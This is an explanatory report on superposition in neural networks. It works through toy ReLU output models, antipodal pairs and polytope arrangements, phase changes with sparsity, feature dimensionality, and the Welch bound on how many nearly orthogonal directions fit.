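# Toy models of superposition, and whether L1 penalties and adversarial training can undo it

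## Features, neurons and superposition

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a dog's snout in an image or a mention of a particular person in a sentence. A layer with 500 dimensions can store 500 features without interference. If it stores 5,000, they have to share dimensions, and a strong signal for one feature looks like a weak signal for several others. Superposition interests researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, because it may explain why many single neurons respond to unrelated things. The clearest evidence about it comes from toy models, which are small networks trained on synthetic data. Work on these models has also suggested ways to remove superposition, including L1 penalties, which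 push a network's activations towards zero, and adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network.

### Activations as vectors, features as directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and applies a simple function to each sum. In this literature, the function is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. A layer's m activations form a vector h, a point in m-dimensional space, and each entry of h is, loosely speaking, one neuron.

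A feature need not coincide with any one entry. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if every feature i has its own direction Wᵢ in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength xᵢ of its feature:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

The n directions are the columns of an m × n matrix W, so the sum can be written as h = Wx. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen", as it would be if gender and royalty each had a direction. Only the step from features to activations is linear. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input, such as one that recognises a snout in an array of pixels.

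We can expect features to lie along directions because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of h, which can pick out such a feature in a single step. If all directions have length one, the dot product Wᵢ · h (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) equals xᵢ plus a term (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ for every other feature j. These extra terms vanish when the directions are orthogonal (at right angles). Otherwise they are a false signal on feature i, known as interference.

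The definition of a feature in a real network is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but this would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. They also considered counting only properties that people can understand, but this would exclude any that a network learns before people understand them. They settled on a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admitted is slightly circular.

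### Polysemantic neurons with and without superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. Polysemanticity is different from superposition, and a layer of two neurons is enough to show the difference.

If feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature, and both neurons are monosemantic. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of rotating both directions by 45 degrees. Feature 1 moves to about (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 to about (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now change whenever either feature does, so both are polysemantic. But the dot product of the directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original values exactly. The features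 are not in superposition, because there are two dimensions for two features.

A third feature's direction must overlap at least one of the others, because a plane holds at most two mutually orthogonal directions. The most even arrangement spaces the three directions 120 degrees apart, which makes every pairwise dot product −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the dot products of h with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which recovers all three feature values exactly from two numbers. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the same procedure gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and h is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

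Shi and colleagues include two conditions in their definition of superposition. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder (a procedure that computes the feature values from h) must recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. The second condition matters because any number of directions can fit in a plane if the feature values don't have to be recoverable.

Superposition in a layer of neurons guarantees polysemantic neurons, since with more features than neurons some neuron must serve more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Rotation is one cause, and the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several others. Training may stop at a good but imperfect solution that happens to mix features. Two features that usually occur together may share a neuron because separating them gains little. A computation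 may also need the mixture. For example, a small network can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first, so its neurons respond to both inputs even though there are only two features. The essay gives no demonstrated case of this kind from a real network, and it attributes a substantial share of observed polysemanticity to superposition. The distinction still matters when judging remedies, because a method that only turns the feature directions to line up with the neurons will make the neurons look much cleaner in the rotated case but will not reduce superposition when three features share two dimensions.

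### When a neuron is worth interpreting

The 45-degree example raises an awkward point. If a rotation loses nothing, why should anyone care which way the axes point?

In some layers, there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to have an interpretable meaning. Elhage and colleagues imagine applying a random invertible matrix to a set of word embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow. The network still computes the same function, but each coordinate now represents something different. The coordinates of the residual stream in a transformer language model, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, are arbitrary in the same way.

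A ReLU on the layer removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. In the rotated code, feature 2 active alone gives h = (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). Reading along the two feature directions now gives 0.5 for feature 1, which was absent, and 0.5 for feature 2, which should have been 1. The same ReLU would leave the unrotated code unchanged. The axes are now special directions, and the layer has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. They reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of such a layer, such as those in an image network or in a transformer's MLP layers (the multilayer perceptron blocks between its attention layers). A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not ensure that they do, and when there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

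### Sparsity, norms and errors

The harm from overlap depends on how often features are active together. The sparsity S of a feature is the probability that it is zero on a given input, and its density p = 1 − S is the probability that it is active. Many natural features are very sparse. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. If the three features in the plane are active independently of each other, then with p = 0.1, about 10 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain two or more. With p = 0.01, the figure is about 1 percent.

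This report uses three measures of a vector's size. The L0 norm counts the non-zero entries, the L1 norm adds up their absolute values, and the L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squares. For (3, 0, −4), they are 2, 7 and 5. The L1 norm depends on a vector's direction as well as its length, which matters for the remedies. For example, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have an L2 norm of 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and about 1.41. An L1 penalty, which adds the sum of absolute activations to the quantity that training minimises, therefore favours vectors that lie along the axes. Elhage and colleagues mention it alongside the activation function as a way to give a layer a privileged basis.

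Training minimises the loss. In the toy models, the loss is usually the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the network's output and the correct values. Researchers can weight each feature's error by an importance to make some features matter more than others. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to cause the largest possible error, within a fixed limit such as a maximum L2 norm for the change. Adversarial training includes such examples in the training data, usually mixed with unaltered ones, to make the network robust to them.

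### Origins of the idea

Neuroscientists were discussing nerve cells with several meanings in the 1960s, and Geoffrey Hinton considered related questions about artificial networks in the early 1980s. Mathematicians developed compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a vector with few non-zero entries from fewer measurements than it has entries. This problem is similar to reading many sparse features from a small layer.

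Arora, Li and colleagues used the word "superposition" in language processing in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), which studies the embeddings of words with several meanings. "Tie" can be a garment, a drawn match or a physical act, and they argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have had. In their mathematical model of how text arises, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that carry that meaning. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous ones and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. For embeddings from a standard method, GloVe, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal ones) was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. A second method did somewhat worse, at 0.72 and 0.75. They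 then used sparse coding, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a shared set, and found about 2,000 such directions, many of which matched recognisable topics. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations in a similar way, later applied this approach on a larger scale.

The modern usage comes from research on image classifiers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined a network called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items, which indicated that it was not detecting something subtle they have in common. A neuron in a middle layer was more revealing. It detects cars and little else, responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the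 car detector's connections spread over many neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network had already isolated the car feature before mixing it with others, the mixing is hard to attribute to a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues named the phenomenon superposition and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. This explanation was plausible for the one circuit, but they did not test it.

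In June 2022 an Anthropic paper, *Softmax Linear Units*, reported that changing the activation function made noticeably more neurons in a language model understandable, with little loss of performance. It also reported signs that the change worked partly by hiding other features, which became harder to find. Elhage and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition* that September. As far as they knew, it was the first unambiguous demonstration that a neural network stores features in superposition. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results, and their comments appear with the paper.

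### Why toy models

Superposition makes it hard to list all of a network's features. Elhage and colleagues argue that being able to go through every feature and check that none involves deliberately deceiving users would be a great step towards guaranteeing that a network will never do so. If every feature had its own neuron, a list of the neurons would be enough. In superposition, that list leaves out features, which may be exactly the rare ones that an inspector is looking for. Superposition also makes computations harder to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 possible connections between meanings, which nobody can examine one at a time. Neurons in language models are also hard to describe. The essay on polysemanticity cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language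 model, in which a short explanation captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them.

Elhage and colleagues count any method that makes it possible to list a network's features as a solution to superposition. One approach is to train a network that has no superposition, which is the purpose of an L1 penalty on its activations and a possible use of adversarial training. Another is to find the overlapping directions after ordinary training. The two approaches can also be combined.

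In a real network it is hard to know whether these methods have worked, because nobody has a correct list of features to compare with. An investigator who finds a direction can test how well a verbal description predicts its activity, or change the activations along it and see whether the output changes. Shi and colleagues note that these tests support claims of different strength, since a direction can be easy to describe and still have no effect on what the network does.

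In a toy model, the features are known because the experimenter generates the inputs. Each coordinate of x is a feature by construction, with a sparsity and an importance that the experimenter chooses. After training, the columns of W show which features the network kept, in which directions, and how far they overlap. The experimenter can then apply a penalty or an attack and measure what changes. The drawback is that the experimenter has to build in the assumptions that features are sparse, that they outnumber the dimensions, and, in the basic experiments, that they occur independently. The simplest of these networks, the ReLU output model, compresses n features into m dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them.

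## The toy model and why sparse features share dimensions

### The ReLU output model

Elhage and colleagues generate the inputs of the ReLU output model at random. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, independently of the other features. In most runs every feature has the same S. They picture x as the activations of a larger, idealised network in which each feature has its own neuron, and the m-dimensional layer as the smaller network that people train.

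The network has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is again the matrix of feature directions, and Wᵀ is its transpose (rows and columns swapped), so output i is ReLU(Wᵢ · h + bᵢ). The model uses the same direction Wᵢ to write feature i into the layer and to read it out, so Wᵢ is unambiguously the direction that represents the feature. The final ReLU stands in for the activation function that a real network would apply when it later uses the features.

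Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also train a linear model, which is identical except that it has no ReLU, so x′ = Wᵀh + b. Any difference between the two must therefore come from the ReLU. Researchers still use the ReLU output model as a test case. For example, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to check a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. In this model, those mechanisms should be the columns of W.

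### Which features the trained models keep

The length of Wᵢ shows whether a trained model represents feature i. It is about 1 if it does and about 0 if it does not. To see whether the feature shares its dimension, Elhage and colleagues project all the other directions onto it and add up the squares:

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. The sum is 0 for a feature orthogonal to all the others and 1 for a feature in an antipodal pair, where two features have opposite directions. When the sum is 1 or more, some group of other features can produce as strong a signal along Wᵢ as feature i itself.

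The main small experiment has 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so each feature matters 30 percent less than the one before it and the last matters about a thousandth as much as the first. The linear model gives each of the five most important features its own dimension and drops the other fifteen. For each dropped feature, it outputs the feature's average value, which it stores in the bias. Sparsity doesn't change this solution, which resembles principal component analysis, a method that compresses data by keeping the directions along which the data varies most.

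The ReLU model does the same when every feature is always active. As the features become sparser, it starts to represent more than five. The less important features share dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important keep their own. As sparsity increases further, more important features also begin to share, until every feature is in superposition and the arrangements are no longer simple pairs. At that point some of the overlaps between directions are positive, and negative biases appear. Elhage and colleagues describe the results of a larger experiment, with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importances of 0.9ⁱ, as essentially a rescaled version of the same picture.

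The stages are clearer in an even smaller example with five features in two dimensions. When all the features are dense, the model keeps two. At 80 percent sparsity it keeps four, as two antipodal pairs at right angles to each other, and drops the least important feature. At 90 percent it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) replicated these results and found 16 or 17 features represented in 5 dimensions and 41 to 46 in 20 dimensions. It treats superposition as shown when the network gives directions of appreciable length to more features than it has dimensions. Overlap alone proves little, because some directions have to overlap whenever there are more features than dimensions.

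### Benefit and interference

Why does the linear model never do this? Elhage and colleagues adapt a result by Andrew Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, and show that the linear model's loss is proportional to a sum of two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the left-hand sum feature benefit. It falls to zero as the directions reach length one, so it rewards the model for representing more features. The right-hand sum is interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap.

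Take two features in one dimension, with importances 1 and I, where I is at most 1. Each direction is then a single number. If the model keeps only feature 1, W = (1, 0), the feature-benefit sum is I and the interference is zero. If it stores both as an antipodal pair, W = (1, −1), the feature-benefit sum is zero but the interference is 1 + I. Sharing always gives a higher loss, and making the features rarer does not help because it shrinks both sums by the same factor.

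The linear model does not always prefer orthogonal directions, though. With equal importances, the loss in this example depends only on W₁² + W₂², so every W with a total of 1 is equally good. Linda and Phil, in a post on the forum LessWrong, found similar ties in linear models with exactly one active feature. One case is the triangle of three directions in a plane, whose readouts for a single active feature were 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The best scaling multiplies these readouts by 2/3, which leaves a squared error of 1/3. A model that drops one feature has a squared error of 1 a third of the time, so its average is also 1/3. Adding a ReLU breaks the tie, because the triangle then has no error.

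Linda and Phil trained linear models on inputs with one active feature. Squared error produced no consistent arrangement of the directions, while the fourth power of the error and two forms of cross-entropy did. They conclude from such results that squared error is an unusually bad loss for toy models of superposition. But their calculations cover linear readouts, and Elhage and colleagues reliably obtain superposition with importance-weighted squared error because their model includes a ReLU.

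The choice of loss affects how much features can overlap. The LessWrong post *alternative models of superposition* describes a model whose loss counts only the errors on active features, and it fits dozens of features into two dimensions. This is expected because a false signal on an inactive feature adds nothing to that loss. Its authors spent about 30 hours on the work and say they are not confident in the findings. In the standard model, false signals increase the loss, which limits the overlap.

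### What the ReLU changes

Sparsity matters in the ReLU model because interference depends on how many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues split the loss accordingly, with p = 1 − S:

L = SⁿL₀ + pSⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²Sⁿ⁻²L₂ + … + pⁿLₙ

Lₖ is the loss from inputs with exactly k active features, and its coefficient is the probability of any one combination of k active features. As the features become sparser, the terms with few active features dominate. With 20 features and p = 0.01, about 82 percent of inputs are empty, 17 percent contain one active feature, and less than 2 percent contain more than one.

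The loss on an empty input, L₀, comes only from positive biases, which produce an output when there should be none. The interesting term is L₁. If feature i is active at strength 1 and nothing else is, the activation vector is simply Wᵢ, and summing over the possible choices of i gives

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The two parts are again feature benefit and interference, but each now includes the ReLU. Suppose Wⱼ · Wᵢ = −0.5 and bⱼ = 0. Output j would be −0.5 in the linear model, an error of 0.5. The ReLU changes it to zero, which is correct because feature j is absent. Negative interference therefore adds no error as long as only one feature is active. Positive interference still adds error. If Wⱼ · Wᵢ = 0.5, output j is 0.5 and the ReLU does not change it. This explains why the first shared arrangements to appear are antipodal pairs, whose overlap is entirely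 negative.

A negative bias can also cancel small positive interference. For example, if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2 and each has a squared length of 1.25, activating feature 1 at strength 1 produces a false signal of 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 on feature 2, which a bias of −0.25 cancels exactly. Feature 1 still comes out as 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, because the extra length offsets the bias. But the correction is exact only at full strength. A feature with a true value of 0.5 comes out as 0.375, and anything below 0.2 disappears. Elhage and colleagues found the same compromise in the trained pentagon model, which had slightly negative biases and directions somewhat longer than one.

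None of this protects a feature when an overlapping feature is active at the same time. In an antipodal pair, negative interference then reduces a value that should have been positive. Superposition can still occur at moderate densities because a feature in an antipodal pair overlaps with only one other. With 20 features and p = 0.1, about 61 percent of inputs contain two or more active features, but the chance that both features in a given pair are active is p², or 1 percent. Elhage and colleagues observe that the trained models often arrange features so that each interferes with only a few others, which makes the loss on single active features matter more than the number of active features would suggest.

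### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition can be worked out by hand. It has two features and one dimension, so h is a single number. Feature 1 has importance 1, and feature 2 has importance I, which is at most 1.

One option is to keep feature 1 and drop feature 2. With W = (1, 0), the network reconstructs feature 1 perfectly and has no information about feature 2, so the best it can do is to output a constant. For squared error, the best constant is the average, and the remaining loss is the variance. Feature 2 is active with probability p, and when active it has an average of 1/2 and an average square of 1/3. Its overall average is therefore p/2, which becomes its bias, and its average square is p/3. The loss is

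I(p/3 − p²/4)

The alternative is an antipodal pair with zero bias, W = (1, −1). Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x = (0.8, 0), then h = 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If x = (0, 0.6), then h = −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6. Both reconstructions are exact because the sign of h shows which feature is active and its size shows how strongly.

The code fails when both features are active. If x = (0.8, 0.6), then h = 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0. Feature 1 comes out too low by 0.6 and feature 2 is missing, which is also an error of 0.6. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two independent uniform values is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the loss is

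p²(1 + I)/6

The antipodal pair has the lower loss when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For equal importance, this threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57. The two losses then compare as follows.

| Density p | Keep one feature, fit a bias for the other | Antipodal pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 |
| 4/7 | 0.1088 | 0.1088 |
| 0.3 | 0.0775 | 0.0300 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

At p = 0.1, dropping a feature adds about nine times as much loss as sharing a dimension, and at p = 0.01 about a hundred times as much. A dropped feature causes an error whenever it is active (probability p), while a shared dimension causes an error only when both features are active (probability p²). Lower importance makes sharing less attractive, because sharing also introduces errors on feature 1. If I = 0.1, sharing gives the lower loss only below p = 0.16.

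The calculation compares two fixed weight settings, but training can find others. At p = 4/7 and equal importance, for example, lengthening both directions by about 6 percent cuts the pair's loss from 0.109 to 0.105, because the extra length makes up for some of the signal lost when both features are active. The features could therefore still share a dimension in a trained model at densities slightly above 4/7. Adding an L1 penalty on h would also move the threshold.

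The result does not depend much on the details of the example. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) start with a model that keeps m features in m orthogonal dimensions, then add another feature in the opposite direction to an existing one. For equally important, independent features with any fixed distribution of strengths, the benefit of adding it is roughly proportional to p and the harm to p². A model without superposition is therefore never optimal if the features are sparse enough.

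The notebook *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* lists three requirements for storing two features in one number, h: sparse features, nonnegative values, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A linear readout can only produce reconstructions along a straight line, while the inputs are spread over a square. The ReLU bends that line into an L shape along the two axes, where sparse inputs mostly lie because at least one of the two values is usually zero. The sign of h shows which feature is active. This would fail if values could be negative, because the inputs (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) would both give h = −0.5.

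### Dropping, sharing or dedicating a dimension

The crossing of the two losses explains why superposition can appear abruptly. Suppose that both features are equally important and their density p falls gradually from 1. Above p = 4/7, dropping one feature gives the lower loss. Below it, the antipodal pair does, so the best weight for the dropped feature jumps from 0 to −1. Neither setting changes at that density, but the antipodal pair's loss becomes slightly lower than the other's.

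Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, meaning a discontinuous change. The slope of the lowest available loss jumps where the two losses cross, although the loss itself does not, since the two are equal there. At p = 4/7, the loss of the antipodal pair rises by 0.38 per unit of density, while the loss from dropping a feature rises by only 0.05. Physicists call a transition with such a jump in slope first-order.

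To map the transitions, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both features from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They also calculated which of three fixed settings had the lowest loss, W = (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, −1). Both the trained and the calculated diagrams have three regions. When the features are dense, the model represents only the more important one, so feature 2 goes directly from being dropped to having the only dimension to itself as its importance passes 1. When the features are sparse, there is a region between these two outcomes where they share the dimension. By the formulas above, the three regions meet at I = 1 and p = 4/7. At p = 0.1, sharing is best for any importance between about 0.06 and 17.5, which includes every importance they tested.

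They repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions, varying the importance of the third. They compared four settings: dropping feature 3, dropping one of the others, pairing feature 3 with one of the others, and pairing the other two so that feature 3 has its own dimension. These diagrams also show distinct regions with abrupt boundaries, but a third feature that is more important than the others no longer has to share a dimension. Pairs in separate dimensions do not interfere, so the earlier formulas still apply. At p = 0.1, dropping feature 3 is best when its importance is below about 0.06, and pairing it with another feature is best from there up to 1. Above 1, it is best to pair the two less important features and give feature 3 its own dimension. The calculation leaves out the arrangement in which all three features share the plane, so it does not cover everything a model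 might do.

### How sharp is the change?

The fixed settings make the boundaries look sharper than they are. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension, for all possible weights but without biases. Many of the best solutions only resemble the fixed settings, and in places the best weights change gradually from one kind to another as sparsity changes. This explains why the trained diagram is blurred around the point where the three regions meet.

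McGrath also found a solution that the original diagram had left out. When both features are dense and important, the best weights without a bias are close to (0.71, 0.71), so h carries the sum of the two features and the network cannot separate them. With equal importance, these weights have a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as keeping one feature and fitting a bias for the other. The switch from this solution to the antipodal pair does appear discontinuous. In some cases the loss has two separate minima, and training near a transition may be more likely to end in the worse one, so the best solution cannot always be inferred from a trained model.

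Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, offer a more general explanation of the three outcomes. They treat the m dimensions as a limited resource and ask how much the loss falls when a feature receives a little more of it. If each extra share of a dimension reduces the loss by more than the last, the loss is lowest when every feature receives either a whole dimension or nothing. If each extra share reduces the loss by less than the last, dividing a dimension among several features can give a lower loss. Sparse features have diminishing returns, while dense ones have increasing returns.

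They solved this problem exactly for a different toy model, which squares its activations and computes a weighted sum of squared features instead of reconstructing them. In that model, whether features should share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. Sharing is never optimal at a kurtosis of 3 or less. If features are active with probability p and uniform around zero when active, their kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing can be optimal only below p = 0.6. This threshold is close to the 4/7 in the antipodal example, although the tasks differ.

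With dense features, Scherlis and colleagues' model also jumps from ignoring a feature to giving it a whole dimension. With sparse features, the feature's share of a dimension rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its importance increases. For comparison, they ran the ReLU output model with six features in three or five dimensions, and found a large region where a feature's share stayed close to one half, as it would in an antipodal pair. The abrupt steps within the sharing region therefore seem to depend on the model. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could also keep sharing a dimension when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions, probably because in the three-dimensional case, giving one feature its own dimension would leave the other five to fit into two.

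*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn et al., 2022) found no sharp transition in the neurons of another toy model. As the researchers made features more frequent, the neurons changed smoothly from mostly monosemantic to mostly polysemantic. This direction is the opposite of what would be expected from the ReLU output model, where sharing increases as features become rarer. But the experiment measured the neurons that training happened to produce, and the researchers found that models with the same task could reach solutions that differed in how monosemantic they were.

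The results also depend on model size. Guo and colleagues trained the ReLU output model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of which were active on a typical input. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, one with directions of appreciable length and one with directions close to zero, even though the features were statistically identical. As the researchers widened the model, the fraction of features represented rose continuously until all were represented, though each feature was still either clearly represented or almost absent.

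## How many features fit and how they are arranged

### Features per dimension

Since represented features have directions of length about 1 and dropped ones about 0, the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features that a trained model represents. Their sum is the squared Frobenius norm of W (the sum of the squares of all its entries), and dividing it by the width gives the number of features per dimension:

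features per dimension = ‖W‖_F² / m

Antipodal pairs have 2 features per dimension, and a pentagon in a plane has 2.5. A ratio above 1 indicates superposition as long as the represented features have directions of about length one. The same ratio also tracks how easily an adversary can mislead the model.

Elhage and colleagues plotted the number of dimensions per feature for models with 400 features and 30 dimensions. Within each model, all features had the same importance and density, and only the density differed between models. As the features become sparser, the curve flattens out at 1 and again at 1/2, where it stays over a wide range of densities. At 1/2, the model holds about 60 features in 30 antipodal pairs. The exact sizes matter little, because doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features that the model learns, as long as there are many more features than dimensions.

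### The dimensionality of a feature

An average of 1/2 could hide a mixture of features with plenty of room and features with very little. Elhage and colleagues therefore define a dimensionality for each feature, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes feature i itself, so if all directions have length one, D = 1 / (1 + the sum of the squared overlaps with the other features). A feature orthogonal to all the others has D = 1, and a dropped feature has D = 0.

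In an antipodal pair, the only overlap is −1, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each feature has two overlaps of −1/2, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a regular pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a cosine of 0.309, and two features farther away at 144 degrees, with a cosine of −0.809. The squared cosines are 0.0955 and 0.6545, so D = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545) = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

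In each case, D is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves this for any set of unit directions that forms a tight frame, which covers all parts of its space equally. The rule gives 3/4 for the four corners of a tetrahedron and 3/8 for the eight corners of a square antiprism (two parallel squares, one turned by 45 degrees). The eight corners of a cube also give 3/8, so D alone does not identify the shape.

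Shi and colleagues multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by ‖Wᵢ‖² to show that D is the same quantity as Scherlis and colleagues' share of a dimension. The sum of D over all features is at most m. In the experiment above, 400 features share a total of at most 30, so a model can increase one feature's D only by reducing that of others or by packing the features more efficiently.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

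When Elhage and colleagues plotted D for every feature in these models, the points clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0. The non-zero values match, in that order, the tetrahedron, triangle, antipodal pair, pentagon and square antiprism. No points clustered at 1, although dense models keep 30 features' worth of information. They attribute this to the lack of a preferred basis, which lets a model with dense features store arbitrary mixtures, so no single feature needs its own dimension.

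These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how to place electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible. If every represented feature has length one, all biases are zero and only one feature is active, then the feature-benefit part of the loss is constant. Minimising the rest of the loss means spreading points over a sphere, where the points repel each other according to a somewhat unusual formula. One example is the square antiprism, which solves the Thomson problem for eight points, unlike the more familiar cube.

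Flat and three-dimensional shapes can occur in a space of 30 dimensions because the model divides the space into orthogonal blocks and places a small shape in each. For example, the Thomson solution for five points is a triangular bipyramid, a triangle with one point above it and one below. The triangle lies in one plane, and the other two points form an antipodal pair on the line perpendicular to it. Elhage and colleagues therefore found D = 2/3 for the features in the triangle and D = 1/2 for those in the pair, rather than the 3/5 each would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. Each feature interferes only with the few others in its own block.

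Like the triangle, the tetrahedron loses the input in which all of its features are equally active. With one dimension fewer than features, some nonzero combination of feature values must map to h = 0. If the features are equally important and sparse, this combination is the best one to lose because it is the least likely to occur.

In one model whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, the dimensionalities of some features jumped from one value to another during training, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. Elhage and colleagues suspect that smooth-looking loss curves in larger models consist of many such jumps.

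They also warn that the structure seems "too elegant to be true" and is quite likely to be at least partly peculiar to this toy model. Some evidence already supports this. Shi and colleagues note that Scherlis and colleagues' model, which has a different loss, tends to form one large block, whereas the ReLU model forms several small polytopes. The limit on the total of D is more general because it holds for any matrix W, however it was trained.

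### How many directions fit

An m-dimensional space can hold only m mutually orthogonal directions, but far more nearly orthogonal ones. For any fixed tolerance, such as a cosine similarity below 0.1, the number of directions grows exponentially with m. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about preserving distances when projecting points into fewer dimensions.

The overlap cannot be arbitrarily small, however. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap among n unit directions in m dimensions, ignoring signs, is at least

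√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For 100 directions in 20 dimensions, this is √(80/1980), or about 0.20.

The bound comes from the table of all dot products, WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least n²/m, with equality when those m eigenvalues are equal. That sum is also the sum of the squares of all entries in the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves a total squared overlap of at least n(n − m)/m. In the example this is 400, spread over 9,900 entries, so the average squared overlap is at least 0.040. The largest overlap must therefore be at least the square root of that, 0.20, in absolute value.

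The bound hardly changes as more directions are added. In 20 dimensions, it is 0.22 for 1,000 directions and never exceeds 1/√20, or about 0.224. In 10,000 dimensions, it never exceeds 0.01. The bound is only a lower limit on the largest overlap, and many arrangements exceed it. For the pentagon, the Welch bound is 0.61, but the largest overlap is 0.81. The pentagon does have the lowest possible total squared overlap, 7.5.

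### Why room is not enough

The Welch bound concerns pairs of directions, but an activation vector is a sum of all the active ones, so their false signals add up. In the example of 100 directions in 20 dimensions, where typical overlaps are 0.2, one feature active at strength 1 produces a typical false signal of 0.2 on each of the others, which a small negative bias can remove. When several features are active, their false signals partly cancel if positive and negative overlaps are about equally common, so the typical total grows with the square root of the number of active features. Four features at strength 1 produce a false signal of about 0.4, and 25 produce about 1.0, which is as large as the signal from a feature that is actually active.

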